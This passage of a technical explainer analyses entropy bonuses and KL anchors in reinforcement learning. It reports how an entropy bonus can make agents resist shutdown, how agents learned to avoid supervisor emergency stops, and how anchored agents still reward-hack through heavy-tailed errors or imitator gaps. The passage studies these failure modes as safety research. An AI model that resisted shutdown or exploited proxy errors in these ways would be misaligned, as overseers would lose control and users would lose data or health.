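
Randomness is also useful against an opponent who adapts to the agent's policy. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors. If the guard always watches the same door, a burglar uses the other one and gets in. If the guard chooses a door by flipping a coin and the burglar cannot see the result, the burglar gets in only half the time.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) studies a defender who randomly chooses which connections in a network to monitor. The attacker knows the probability of each arrangement but not which one the defender has drawn. This secrecy is essential, because if the attacker could see the draw before attacking, the defender's result would be an average of the results for fixed arrangements, which can't beat the best of them.

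Similar results hold for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, when attackers try to fool them. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that, in its model of attack and defence, no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack and a simple random mixture can do strictly better. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender's best mixed strategy, a random choice with carefully set probabilities, minimizes the greatest loss an attacker can cause.

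The best mixed strategy is usually not the one with the highest entropy. In the classification game, the defender chooses some detection thresholds more often than others, depending mainly on how much the reward increases at each one. The guard could raise the entropy by sleeping a third of the time, but the burglar would then get in two times out of three.

The disk-space agent has no such opponent. The 900 commands destroy data whether or not anyone can predict which one the agent will run, so making its choice unpredictable does not protect the data.

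### Why a quantilizer chooses at random

Even if randomness is not what makes a trusted-policy quantilizer safe, the quantilizer still randomizes instead of taking the best action that the trusted policy would consider, because the operator doesn't know which actions do hidden harm.

Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among 100 actions and has an average hidden cost of 0.005. All of that cost might come from one action, which would then cost 0.5 each time it was taken. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action could be taking that one, so its expected cost could be 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer takes each of the ten highest-scoring actions 10% of the time, so its expected cost is at most 0.05. Randomizing limits how often the agent takes any one action, and the trusted policy's average cost limits the total cost across all the actions.

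This reasoning concerns the worst case. If the operator knew how likely each possible error was, the agent wouldn't need to randomize, because the expected true reward of a random choice is an average over the actions it might take, and an average can't exceed the best of them. The operator could calculate which action had the highest expected true reward, perhaps one well below the top of the proxy ranking, and have the agent take it every time. That calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about how the errors are distributed, which is a practical reason to keep some randomness. But if the operator reliably knows, for instance, that emptying a certain cache is harmless, an agent that always empties it is safer than any quantilizer that might do something else.

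## Does an entropy bonus reward avoiding shutdown?

An entropy bonus can reward an agent for avoiding shutdown, even if the task gives it no reason to stay on. This happens when training adds up the bonus over all future steps and the agent stops receiving it after shutdown. Anchoring to a trusted policy creates no such incentive, but it may not stop an agent that has other reasons to resist shutdown.

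### The value of having options

In a task with many steps, designers usually apply a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The value V(s) of a state s is the most the agent can expect to collect from there on, including bonuses. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing, which equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. With an entropy bonus,

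V(s) = maximum over π of [Σ π(a) Q(s,a) + β H(π)]

As in a single decision, the best policy is π(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β). Taking logarithms gives −β ln π(a) = β ln Z − Q(s,a). The bonus is the average of −β ln π(a), so the Q terms cancel and leave

V(s) = β ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

With an anchor, Schulman and colleagues obtain an average weighted by the reference policy instead of a sum:

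V(s) = β ln Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

If all n available actions have the same Q, the sum gives V = Q + β ln n, while the average gives V = Q. An entropy bonus therefore makes a state more valuable simply because it offers more options, and an anchor does not.

### The value of staying on

Consider an agent that has ten equally good actions at every step and never earns any task reward. Each step is worth β ln 10 plus the discounted value of the next step, so V = β ln 10 + γV, or

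V = β ln 10 / (1 − γ)

At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of the agent's entropy bonuses is 0.1 × 2.303 / 0.01, or about 23 units of reward. Shutdown has a value of zero because the agent collects no rewards or bonuses after it.

If an eleventh action shuts the agent down, an agent that picked uniformly among the eleven would shut down after 11 steps on average. The agent with the bonus almost never shuts down, because it gives up a little entropy now to collect far more later. Each of the other ten actions has a future value of 0.99 × 230 ≈ 228 units, so the agent is exp(228), or about 10⁹⁹, times as likely to choose it as to choose shutdown. The probability of shutdown is therefore about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ per step.

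The incentive grows with the agent's planning horizon. Continued operation is worth 2.3 units at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.999. It also grows with the number of actions available. If the disk-space agent has ten commands as an ordinary user and 1,000 as an administrator, gaining administrator rights raises the value of continued operation from 23 to 69 units, whatever the commands do.

Other arguments that agents will avoid shutdown, like Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, depend on which goals an agent is likely to have. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes one by Krakovna and Kramar about agents in situations outside their training. For any learned reward that favours shutdown, they find equally likely rewards that favour staying on, and rewards that favour shutdown become an ever smaller share as more states are added in which the agent can stay. The argument from the entropy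 bonus doesn't depend on such an assumption about goals, because the bonus adds the same 23 units whatever reward the agent has learned, provided that its ten actions remain equally good.

### How the designer counts the bonus

Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy removes the incentive to avoid shutdown. The two differ by a constant β ln N per step, which does not affect a one-step decision, but over many steps an agent that stays on collects it more often. Without this constant, the agent with ten equally good actions has V = γV, so V = 0, and is indifferent to shutdown.

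*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy et al., 2022) compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform policy. The simulated agents lived in a grid of four rooms, received no task reward and had to find food to stay alive. Death was permanent, and a dead agent could only do nothing. The agent with the entropy bonus kept itself fed. The agent with the KL penalty died very quickly, because following a uniform policy incurred no penalty whether it was alive or dead.

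The KL version removes the incentive to avoid shutdown only if shutdown also carries no penalty. Suppose the reference policy still spreads its probability over ten actions after shutdown, when the agent has only one. The agent then incurs a penalty of β ln 10 at every later step, so shutdown is worth −23 units and staying on is worth 0, which is the same 23-unit gap as before. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note this equivalence but find it hard to justify a reference policy that includes impossible actions.

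The difference matters in ordinary training too. Schulman and colleagues tested both versions on Atari games, running each game only twice. The version with an entropy bonus did slightly better than a standard algorithm, while the KL version did worse. They suggest the benefit may have come from the constant, because adding a positive constant to the reward encourages longer episodes.

Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, which can reverse the incentive. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) point out in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that an agent with a small range of actions may end a task early to avoid a negative bonus. The unit of measurement can also determine the direction of the incentive. Suppose an agent chooses a position uniformly along one metre at every step, again with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Continuing to run is worth 46 units of reward if the designer measures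 in centimetres, nothing in metres and −69 in kilometres.

A designer can also avoid the problem by applying the bonus only to the current decision. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" version because it ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps. The bonus still makes the agent vary its choices, so its response to a shutdown command may be partly random, but it doesn't make a longer future more valuable. According to Yu and colleagues, proximal policy optimization uses entropy this way, while soft actor-critic also adds it to future returns. Of the two, therefore, only soft actor-critic creates the incentive to avoid shutdown.

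### Agents that avoid finishing

No known experiment has tested whether an entropy bonus changes how often an agent resists being switched off. The closest evidence comes from tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails.

Yu and colleagues built a simple task with five positions in a row. The agent starts at the left and loses 0.05 units of reward per step until it reaches the right end, where the task finishes. At each step it chooses a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move it right. Choosing uniformly has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2 adds about 0.14 per step, and the agent gains 0.09 per step instead of losing 0.05. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever is worth almost 9 units, while finishing is worth nothing.

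Soft actor-critic behaved as this calculation predicts. With the entropy bonus's weight fixed at 0.2, it made hardly any progress in nine training runs. When it could adjust the weight, it eventually learned to finish every time, but more slowly than two modified versions. One used entropy only for the current decision, and the other subtracted the running average of the bonus from future returns. Yu and colleagues then changed the task so that it continued after the agent reached the right end and the agent received the bonus there too. All three versions then learned equally well, which is good evidence that the original failure came from losing the bonus at the end of the task.

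A two-legged walking robot showed similar behaviour. It earned reward for moving forward, and falling ended the episode with a penalty of 100. After about a million training steps, soft actor-critic had learned to do the splits and stay on the ground without moving forward, which prolonged the episode until the time limit. Avoiding the penalty for falling could also explain this, but the two modified versions faced the same penalty and quickly abandoned the behaviour. The bonus had shrunk to almost nothing by about 1.2 million steps, yet the robot was still doing the splits at two million.

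The effect does not appear in every task. In four other tasks, where simulated robots had to run as fast as possible, the three versions performed similarly. Three of these tasks end early when the robot gets into a bad position, so the designers mostly wanted the robot to stay in the episode anyway.

Yu and colleagues recommend leaving entropy out of future returns, and they found that this usually worked as well as including it, or better. Leaving it out also seemed to preserve some of the robustness that Eysenbach and Levine attribute to entropy bonuses. When an unexpected obstacle appeared in a small navigation task, the version without entropy in its returns scored 9.68, compared with 9.46 for standard soft actor-critic.

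### Agents built to keep their options open

Some researchers have designed agents whose only goal is to keep a wide choice of futures open. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed a physical version, in which a force pushes a system in the direction that most quickly increases the entropy of all the paths it might take over a fixed period from its present state. In simulations, a particle moved to the centre of its box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. In two puzzles based on animal experiments, one disc used another to free a third from a tube, and two discs worked together to pull a string and bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that this could be the basis of a general, perhaps universal, model of adaptive behaviour.

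*Comment* (Kappen, 2013) disputes the mathematics. If time advances in steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies that random noise adds at each step. If the noise is the same everywhere, so is this sum, which means that no direction increases it and the force is zero. Kappen concludes that the theory cannot explain the particle or the pole, although hidden variables might explain the two puzzles. In continuous time the entropy becomes infinite, so it is usually measured relative to a reference process, but the original paper does not specify one.

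Other critics objected to the scope of the claims. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, calls the proposed link between adaptive behaviour and diverse futures "only partially true". Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, writes that a critical *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis seemed aimed mainly at claims Wissner-Gross made outside the paper, especially in a video for a start-up.

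Kappen's objection does not rule out a shutdown incentive. He notes that path entropy could depend on position if the walls absorbed the particle, but the walls in these simulations only made it bounce. For a learning agent, shutdown is like an absorbing wall because it leaves only one possible future.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues apply the idea to agents that choose their own actions, and propose that these agents act to keep as many paths of actions and states open as possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as inverting the traditional picture, because rewards become a means of continuing to live and explore. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct", since an agent that dies has no paths left.

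The agents were least random when closest to death. In the four-room grid, an agent with plenty of energy roamed widely, but one nearly out of energy headed for the food with little or no variation. In another simulation, a mouse led a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. This mouse circled in both directions about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for being alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. An entropy bonus can therefore make an agent try persistently to survive, in ways that are hard to predict.

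The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with no task reward, so the entropy bonus was its only incentive. It learned to stay upright and walk, and when they added a food source and a limited energy supply, it went straight to the food. This is the most direct evidence that the bonus alone can produce self-preservation. But the only threats were falling and running out of energy, and no operator tried to turn the robot off.

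### What an anchor charges for resisting

An anchor never rewards an agent for staying on, because the penalty is zero at best. Whether it prevents resistance depends on how often the trusted policy resists. If the trusted policy never resists shutdown, any policy that sometimes does has an infinite KL divergence from it, and therefore an infinite penalty. If the trusted policy resists with probability p, an agent that is certain to resist receives a penalty of β ln(1/p) for that decision.

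| Trusted policy's chance of resisting | Penalty for certain resistance at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.07 |
| Never | Infinite |

These penalties are small compared with what an agent may gain by staying on. The disk-space agent earns 0.5 for each harmless command, so at γ = 0.99 its future rewards are worth about 50 units. A penalty of 0.69 will not stop it from resisting once to keep them. To raise the penalty to 50, the operator would have to increase β to about 7.2 or find a trusted policy that resists no more than once in 10²¹⁷ attempts. In practice, the operator needs a trusted policy that never resists.

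Repeating the shutdown command helps because the agent is penalized each time it resists. If the operator tries to shut the agent down at every step, always resisting incurs a penalty of 0.69 per step and earns only 0.5, so it is no longer worthwhile. The agent will still resist about 15% of the attempts, compared with 0.1% for the trusted policy.

Even an infinite penalty covers only the actions that the trusted policy never takes. An agent might use ordinary actions to stay out of situations where the operator would want to stop it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports this behavior in a simulated lunar lander. A simulated supervisor triggered an emergency stop whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground, and the agents' only training signal was a penalty for each stop. An agent trained with an entropy bonus avoided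 stops by keeping away from the ground, while one anchored to an existing, imperfect policy avoided them by landing successfully.

The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that many behaviours avoid every stop, and the entropy bonus contains no information about which of them complete the task. The anchor favours what the existing policy tends to do, which helps only if that policy contains useful information. Anchoring to a policy trained only on the stop signal left that policy's success rate of nearly 50% almost unchanged. Every agent in these experiments was trained to avoid stops, so the results show which way of avoiding them each term favours, not whether an entropy bonus would create a motive to avoid them.

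## When does an anchor fail?

An anchor fails when the agent can do something dangerous without moving far from the reference policy, or when the reference itself is not trustworthy. The guarantees for anchoring assume a safe, fixed reference policy and a reward with a known range. In practice, the reference is usually a model trained by imitation, some developers deliberately replace it, and the reward may have no upper limit.

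### An imitation of the trusted policy

Nobody can write down the probability that a careful administrator would issue each command, so developers train a model to predict what trusted people do and measure the agent's divergence from that model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why substituting a model's predictions for the real probabilities is risky.

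An anchor can fail partly because training an imitator makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small, while safety depends on KL(agent‖trusted). Suppose administrators never delete a certain database, but the imitator gives that command a probability of 1%. KL(trusted‖imitator) is then only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the administrators, KL(agent‖trusted), is infinite.

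More training would shrink the 1%, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator cannot shrink it enough in new situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every hypothesis about the trusted people that a computer program can express. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then adjusts the weights by how well each hypothesis predicts. For every hypothesis that fits the records, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never occurred in them, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. The second hypothesis needs a somewhat longer program, and each extra bit halves its weight, but the imitator cannot rule it out because both fit the records equally well.

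If the imitator gives the second hypothesis a weight of w, an agent that follows that hypothesis diverges from the imitator by at most ln(1/w) nats in total, however long it continues. This bound is the core of their Theorem 1. After any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence that depends mainly on the number of bits needed to describe the event and the reward, and not at all on how safely the trusted people behaved.

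In the disk-space example, suppose the operator installs a new storage system that appears nowhere in the administrators' records. The imitator gives a weight of 99.9% to the hypothesis that the administrators stay careful and 0.1% to the hypothesis that they start running only destructive commands. The penalty for the agent's first destructive command is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Because the imitator predicts from the history so far, it then raises the weight of the second hypothesis to 99.9%, and the penalty for the next destructive command is only 0.001 nats. At β = 0.25, the first penalty equals 1.7 units of reward, which the agent recovers within four commands. With an anchor to the administrators' real policy, the penalty would be 3.5 units for every destructive command.

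Collecting more records barely helps. As the records grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened gets harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

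Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, unmodified Mixtral played the student, and a second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the reference policy. Because an ordinary KL penalty often failed to restrain the agent, the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

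With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, earning 0.5 for each empty reply because it counts as neutral. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish the same pattern.

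GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the policy with less optimization.

| Comparison | Less optimized policy judged better | Less optimized policy judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

If an agent always behaves in a way that the reference does only once in 22,000 conversations, its divergence from the reference is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent even that often in real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more common. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance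 that the agent will behave like the reference when one early change can redirect everything that follows.

The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour incurs little penalty when the anchor is an imitator. It does not test whether the policies with the highest reward are simple, which must also be true for the theorem to apply. The researchers trained seven agents and discarded one that had learned too little, so the evidence comes from six.

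### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

On the new storage system, one hypothesis gives the destructive commands a total probability of one in a million, and the other gives the harmless commands zero. The imitator uses the lower probability for each command, and these add up to one in a million, so it almost always asks. Once an administrator demonstrates one harmless command, that rules out the second hypothesis and the imitator can act again. With a realistic number of hypotheses, it would need more demonstrations.

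If the trusted people's true policy is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any KL budget measured from the imitator then also holds when measured from the trusted policy, and actions that the trusted people never take keep zero probability. Cohen and colleagues show that the true policy is among the plausible hypotheses with high probability if the imitator discards hypotheses cautiously enough.

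Each request takes human attention, and the theory guarantees only that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at decision t satisfies this and would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a group of separately trained models, but hesitate to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible.

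Replacing KL divergence with another distance can make an anchor less safe. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on that distance lets an agent cause a disaster 1% of the time, even if the trusted policy never does and the operator knows that policy exactly.

### Rewards with extreme errors

An anchored agent can raise any action's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β), but this limit holds only if there is a largest possible reward R. Without one, the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, an agent can reach an arbitrarily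 high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy.

Suppose the tool that measures freed disk space sometimes reports far too much. Under the trusted policy, an error larger than t units of reward occurs with probability 1/t². The agent learns which commands trigger these errors and raises the probability to 10/t. Each such error adds at least t to the proxy reward, so the average proxy reward rises by at least 10 for any t.

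| Error larger than | Probability under trusted policy | Probability under agent | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

The agent gets the same gain at a smaller divergence by aiming for rarer and larger errors. Even with β = 1,000, the penalty in the last row is only 0.15. If the probability fell as exp(−t) instead, any policy that gained 10 units would have a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

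In the last row, the agent earns a huge proxy reward but does no better at the real task than the trusted policy, because the two behave almost identically. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of all benefit catastrophic Goodhart. Any actual damage depends on what the rare commands do. In the first row, those commands become 10,000 times as common, which matters if they destroy data.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues admit that the errors probably aren't independent in practice.

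In a test for heavy tails, two reward models each scored 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A separate search looked for texts that one of the reward models scored unusually highly. A chat model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from its original policy and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. So current reward models of this kind do not seem to let a policy gain a lot of reward while staying close to the original, although future sources of reward might.

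In principle, the developer can remove the problem by capping each individual reward score at a level that is low relative to β. Kwa and colleagues warn against capping only the average, because once the average is near its cap, the agent gains most by returning to the reference policy while keeping a few enormous errors.

A quantilizer still caps harm when reward errors have heavy tails, but it may lose its benefits. Kwa and colleagues prove that choosing only outputs above a reward threshold also yields no real improvement in the limit if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true quality.

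### Small changes that lead to different outcomes

An anchor usually compares two policies one decision at a time, so it can miss small differences that add up. Suppose a trusted insulin controller chooses between a slightly higher and a slightly lower dose with equal probability, while an agent chooses the lower dose 60% of the time. Their divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision. After 1,000 decisions, the agent has given about 600 lower doses. The trusted controller would give that many in fewer than one in a billion runs of the same length. The change is clear from the total divergence of 20 nats, but not from the average per decision.

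*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found this failure in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. An agent gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, so its individual decisions looked close to that policy's, but it let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

To fix this, they compare the situations that the two policies reach. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. They penalize the χ² divergence between the two measures, which is the ratio of the agent's measure to the trusted policy's, averaged under the agent's measure, minus 1.

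The justification starts from a definition. A proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two may disagree completely elsewhere. If the agent never goes where the reference never goes, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

with both improvements measured from the reference policy in standard deviations. At r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, an agent that improves the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must improve the true reward by at least 0.375. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can almost never provide a guarantee of this kind.

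The definition excludes some dangerous proxies. In the disk-space example, the trusted policy's harmless commands all score the same, so the proxy varies only because it overrates the rare destructive commands. The correlation is negative, so the theorem does not apply.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in four simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher values are better.

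| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
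| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing visited states instead of actions, and switching from KL to χ² adds little. The switch matters most in the tomato-watering gridworld. In the pandemic task, KL did slightly better than χ² in a further version that compared states and ignored actions. The evidence for comparing visited states is therefore stronger than the evidence for χ².

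For a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent because the reply determines the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. In their single-reply test, a χ² penalty raised the true score from 16.37 to 16.94 and a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, but the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs, so this is weak evidence for a difference.

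### Do χ² penalties help?

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that the guarantee is weaker than it needs to be. They work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation and train the agent against it. With P for the proxy improvement, and improvements again in standard deviations, the guaranteed true improvement becomes

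r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the example above, this gives 0.46 instead of 0.375. The new formula still contains χ², so the dispute is about how to use the divergence.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault. An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the ratio between the two policies' measures. That network received too few updates, and the agent still visited places that the reference never did. Training the network longer reduced these visits. The new method achieved the best worst-case scores, as expected, since it optimizes them, but its ordinary true reward was only competitive. Liu and colleagues also point out that the penalty strength in the earlier experiments was chosen by looking at the true reward, which real developers cannot do.

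Other papers also disagree about χ². *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO, Huang, Zhan and colleagues' method for learning from human preferences, because of χPO's stronger performance. χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which gives 1,006.9 instead of 6.9 for an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, however, a χ² method did worse than lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. Kwa and colleagues agree with the critics of KL, and note that KL's weakness remains when developers apply it to visited states.

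According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty, and many alternatives appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

### A reference that developers reset

An agent whose reference is its own previous policy can drift far from where it started, and some developers now use this deliberately. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and puzzles in a series of runs. As training progressed, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and updates shrank. When scores on test problems stalled or fell, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. Scores then recovered and kept rising.

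Programs checked the answers to set the rewards, but at one stage the model still began repeating its answers without ending them. The team corrected this by changing the reward. The original anchor offered little protection because its penalty weight was only 0.0001. For a reward between 0 and 1, that makes the largest factor exp(10,000).

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed anchor can also slow learning. Basic training raises an answer's adjustable score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1/6, a good answer earns 0.9 and has a probability of 1/2, and 100 answers that earn 0 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.62, so the learning rate is multiplied by 0.064 to get the increase in the best answer's score and by 0.142 to get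 the increase in the good answer's. The good answer's score rises so much faster that the best answer loses probability, even though the average reward goes up.

They call this coverage collapse and prove that it can make training exponentially slow. A weak anchor does not prevent the collapse, but a strong one keeps the agent far from the highest reward. Resetting the reference avoids this problem because each stage can use a strong anchor, and the small improvements add up across stages. They prove that the agent then approaches the maximum reward if the updates are accurate enough.

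That helps only if the reward is right. For the disk-space agent, the theorem means that training efficiently produces a policy that destroys data at every step.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) agree, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that resets do nothing but weaken the original anchor if training solves every stage exactly. In a summarization task, however, resets produced better summaries than any fixed weight they tried, as judged by a stronger reward model that stood in for the truth. The share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for one model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for another, but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for a third.

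They attribute the gain to the path that training takes. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the agent settles in a flat region, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and the next stage starts from there. The proxy is more accurate in flat regions because exploitable errors tend to be sharp peaks. On a second dataset of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed anchor for the smallest model but worse for two larger ones.

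Ackermann and colleagues had more consistent success when they dropped the anchor and penalized steep slopes directly. On the instruction dataset, the slope penalty beat both anchors at all three model sizes. But they acknowledge that a flat region can also be wrong. The disk-space proxy is an example, since all 900 destructive commands share the same inflated score. A slope penalty also doesn't limit rare actions.

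*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a moving reference increases the risk of reward hacking in image generators. Its method keeps a second, fixed reference to limit the drift. A fixed reference also limits drift in the disk-space agent. When the moving reference and the fixed, trusted one each have a weight of 0.25, the destructive share settles at 7.4 in a million, no matter how many updates follow.

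### A reference that is unsafe or too weak

An anchor preserves the reference policy's faults as well as its strengths. If the administrators were careless and destroyed data in 1% of decisions, the anchored agent would destroy data in 6.9% of decisions at β = 0.25 and in about 60% at β = 0.1.

The anchor would do harm even after someone repaired the reward. If destructive commands correctly scored 0, an agent that only maximized the reward would never run them, but an anchored agent would still run them 0.6% of the time at β = 1, because the penalty pulls it towards the administrators' habits.

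Cohen and colleagues require only that the reference avoid the particular outcomes the operator fears, not that it be good at everything. If the operator can recognize some of these outcomes in advance and removes them from the reference before training, the anchored agent will never choose them. It could still cause harms that nobody thought to remove.

A harmless trusted policy can still be too weak for the task. Suppose it solves a problem once in a million attempts, and solving it earns one more unit of reward than failing. The anchored agent succeeds half the time only if β is below about 0.072. An exploit that is equally rare under the trusted policy and earns the same reward is then just as likely as the solution, as it would be with a quantilizer. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this drawback, and write that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman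 system achieves.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with several penalty weights. Larger weights kept the model closer to its reference but restricted exploration. The paper's alternative, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates mainly where the reward model is unreliable and reached a higher peak of true quality at a moderate KL divergence.

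Image generators have a similar problem. They usually rely on guidance, a technique that improves the match between picture and prompt. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* warns that a strong anchor to the same model without guidance can pull the trained model towards low-quality images. Its method therefore weakens the anchor for images with low rewards, which need large corrections, and strengthens it for images with high rewards, where exploits are more likely. For the disk-space agent, this would make the anchor strongest for the destructive commands, since they have the highest scores.

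## What happens when training uses one without the other?

Language models trained on a learned reward with only an entropy bonus tend to overoptimize the reward, while an anchor with a well-chosen weight can prevent this. Models can do well without an anchor if they learn from a fixed set of comparisons or if a program can reliably check their answers. An anchor can limit the harm from bad training data, but it sometimes stops a model from learning unfamiliar tasks.

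### A direct comparison on summarization

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy. Some runs penalized KL divergence from the model as it was before this training. Others had an entropy bonus divided by the length of the summary. The language model GPT-4o-mini then judged how often each model's summaries beat reference summaries.

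The smaller model won 30–35% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning and 50–55% after a good run with a KL penalty. The penalty worked well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but runs with an entropy bonus overoptimized at that rate, whatever the bonus's weight. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ produced reasonably good summaries. However, a control run with the bonus set to zero also won about 50% of comparisons, so the smaller updates caused the improvement, not the bonus.

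With the larger model, no entropy-bonus run beat the original model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The KL penalty gave strong results at a learning rate 20 times as high over the same number of steps.

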